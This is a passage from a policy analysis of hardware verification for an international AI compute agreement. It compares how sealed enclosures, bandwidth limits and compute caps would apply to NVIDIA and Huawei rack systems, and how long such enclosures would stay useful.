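A prover could use the exposed network to add chips. A full 384-chip system has no free switch ports, but Zuo and colleagues show that a 352-chip system needs the same number of switches. The smaller system would have 448 spare links, enough to connect 32 undeclared chips in another cabinet. Encryption probably can't prevent this on the current CloudMatrix. Xu presented Huawei's later Kunpeng 950 as the first data-centre CPU in its line with confidential computing, so the CPUs in a CloudMatrix don't have it.

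Putting all 16 cabinets in one enclosure works much better because the fast network stays inside. The wall is then crossed by 384 slower ports, with a total capacity of 19.2 terabytes per second, and by the storage and management links. The fast network has about eight times the capacity of those ports, compared with 18 times on an NVL72.

The larger enclosure also suits the workload. Zuo and colleagues spread one model over 320 processor dies to generate answers. Each chip has two dies, so the job needs 160 chips, or five compute cabinets. Their system generates up to 1,943 tokens per second per chip. If all 384 chips did this at once, at 200 bytes per token, the answers would need only about 1.2 gigabits per second of bandwidth.

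Their design sends the intermediate results between prompt-reading and answer-writing chips over the slower network, so the operator would have to put that network's switches inside the enclosure too, or move the traffic to the fast network. A single 10-gigabit uplink would then probably be enough for ordinary inference.

Enclosing everything puts more chips behind one wall and means more repairs inside it. At the 5% yearly rate used earlier, 384 chips would need about 19 repairs a year, compared with 3.6 for NVL72. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* counts 6,912 optical modules in the system, which presumably includes those in the slower network. If 1% of them failed each year, technicians would have to enter about 69 more times. The verifier should therefore use a walk-in enclosure with separate locked compartments, so that someone replacing a module in a switch cabinet can't reach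 the AI chips.

### What an agreement should call a sealed unit

A treaty between the United States and China would have to cover both NVIDIA's racks and the CloudMatrix. Defining the sealed unit as a rack would be easy to draft and would suit NVIDIA's machines. For a CloudMatrix, it would mean either monitoring thousands of fast fibres or accepting that most of the traffic goes unrecorded. Chinese negotiators could fairly object to the monitoring, and American negotiators to the unrecorded traffic.

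A rule that allows one rack would also become weaker with each generation, because newer racks are faster. By the earlier estimate, one GB200 rack would need about 18 months to train DeepSeek's V3. Xu's comparison implies that a Vera Rubin NVL72 performs about 1.2 exaFLOPS, or 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, in the 8-bit format that V3's training mostly used. At the same efficiency, it could train V3 in about 190 days, nearly three times as fast.

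Defining the unit by its fast network keeps the heavy traffic inside, but allows enormous units. An NVL72 would be one unit with 72 chips, and a full Atlas 950 would be one with 8,192. Huawei rates the Atlas at 8 exaFLOPS in the same format, enough to train V3 in about 28 days. American companies would benefit from this loophole too, since Google's pods are even larger. The rule would also give every manufacturer a reason to extend its fast network.

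Limiting the data that crosses the enclosure's boundary avoids tying the agreement to either company's layout. For inference, the limit could be 10 gigabits per second, as long as the enclosure has no other links. But this limit isn't sufficient by itself, because a prover could enclose a whole data hall, connect it to the outside with a low-bandwidth cable, and train a forbidden model inside.

The best definition therefore limits both the bandwidth crossing the enclosure's edge and the computing power inside it, and lets each side choose how many cabinets to enclose. Every fast link would have to end inside the enclosure or be physically disconnected.

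Suppose the computing limit were 1.2 exaFLOPS, the capacity of one Vera Rubin NVL72. Xu puts each Ascend 950 chip at about one petaFLOPS, a thousandth of an exaFLOPS, so Huawei's operators could enclose the 1,024-chip Atlas 950, with about 16 compute cabinets and their switches. A whole CloudMatrix 384 would also fit within the limit. Google could enclose about 260 Ironwood TPUs at 4.6 petaFLOPS each, or about four racks. In each case, a secret run as large as V3's would take at least about six months, so inspectors could set the time between memory wipes accordingly.

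The limit should refer to computing power because companies count chips differently. Xu said the Atlas 950 would have 56.8 times as many processors as NVIDIA's NVL144. NVIDIA later renamed that system the Vera Rubin NVL72, counting packages instead of the two GPU dies in each. By the new count, the ratio is 114. The meaning of NVL576 has changed even more, from a single Kyber rack in the 2025 plan to eight separate racks in the 2026 plan. A treaty that listed product names could therefore permit a system its negotiators had never considered.

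Operators of Huawei's Atlas 950 could also meet a one-cabinet rule by disconnecting the fibres between cabinets. Huawei says the system grows in steps of 64 chips and has direct electrical connections between boards, so a single cabinet could probably work alone. But it would have only about a nineteenth of the computing power of a Vera Rubin rack. China is unlikely to accept that as equal treatment, though single cabinets could be useful at small or especially sensitive sites.

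Equal computing power wouldn't make the enclosures equally secure. A wall around 20 cabinets has more doors and other openings than a wall around one, so the verifier could reasonably ask for more sensors and guards. Large training runs would still need a boundary around the building or cluster.

A domestic American regulator would face a smaller version of this problem. It could seal NVIDIA and AMD systems by the rack, Amazon's in pairs of racks, and Google's in groups of racks with locked optical switches. Applying the same two limits to every system would keep the rule from favouring one supplier.

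### How long an enclosure would stay useful

A steel shell built for the NVL72's frame should remain usable for several chip generations. Tom's Hardware expected the first Vera Rubin systems to use the same infrastructure as the GB200 (*Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*, 2025). Dotson reports in *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs* (2026) that NVIDIA gave the Vera Rubin rack and compute tray designs to the Open Compute Project in October 2026. An enclosure designer can therefore work from published drawings.

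Kyber's reported delay would keep the shell useful for longer. 龙's article says that NVIDIA will make up for the delay by selling many more racks of the current type, including a Rubin Ultra version. EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) reports the bank Nomura's estimates of 60,000 NVL72 racks in 2026 and 75,000 in 2027. That market is large enough to justify proper tooling for the panels.

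An enclosure built only for the GB200 would still have little value because it would arrive late in the rack's useful life. Petrie and Aarne use an estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years for how long older hardware stays useful for frontier work. If that holds for the GB200, a rack installed in early 2025 will stop being useful for that work between late 2027 and early 2029. An enclosure that became available at the end of 2027 would protect it for little more than a year at best. The same enclosure on a Vera Rubin rack installed at the end of 2027 would be useful until at least mid-2030, and perhaps late 2031.

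The fittings would need replacing sooner. Vera Rubin's power and airflow differ from the GB200's, so the power filters and ducts have to change even if the frame doesn't. The designer should put these parts in removable panels and expect to revise them with every new model, roughly once a year. The sensors would also need new reference readings. Kyber would probably need a new shell, and so would Helios, because of its width.

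Huawei's cabinets are a poorer basis for a long-lived design because the company plans a new chip generation every year, and the layouts change with each one. In 2025 Xu announced an Atlas 960 with 15,488 chips in 220 cabinets for late 2027. A year later Huawei launched the Atlas 960E, which has up to 4,096 chips and, according to newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), combines short copper links with long optical ones. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the first Ascend 960 chips are now due in early 2027.

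For these systems, the verifier should build a partition inside the data hall instead of fitting steel to each cabinet. Twenty cabinets would take up about 125 square metres at the Atlas 950's planned spacing of about 6.25 square metres per cabinet. The partition walls could stay in place for a decade while the operator replaced the machines inside, provided there was room to expand the power filters, pipes and gateways.
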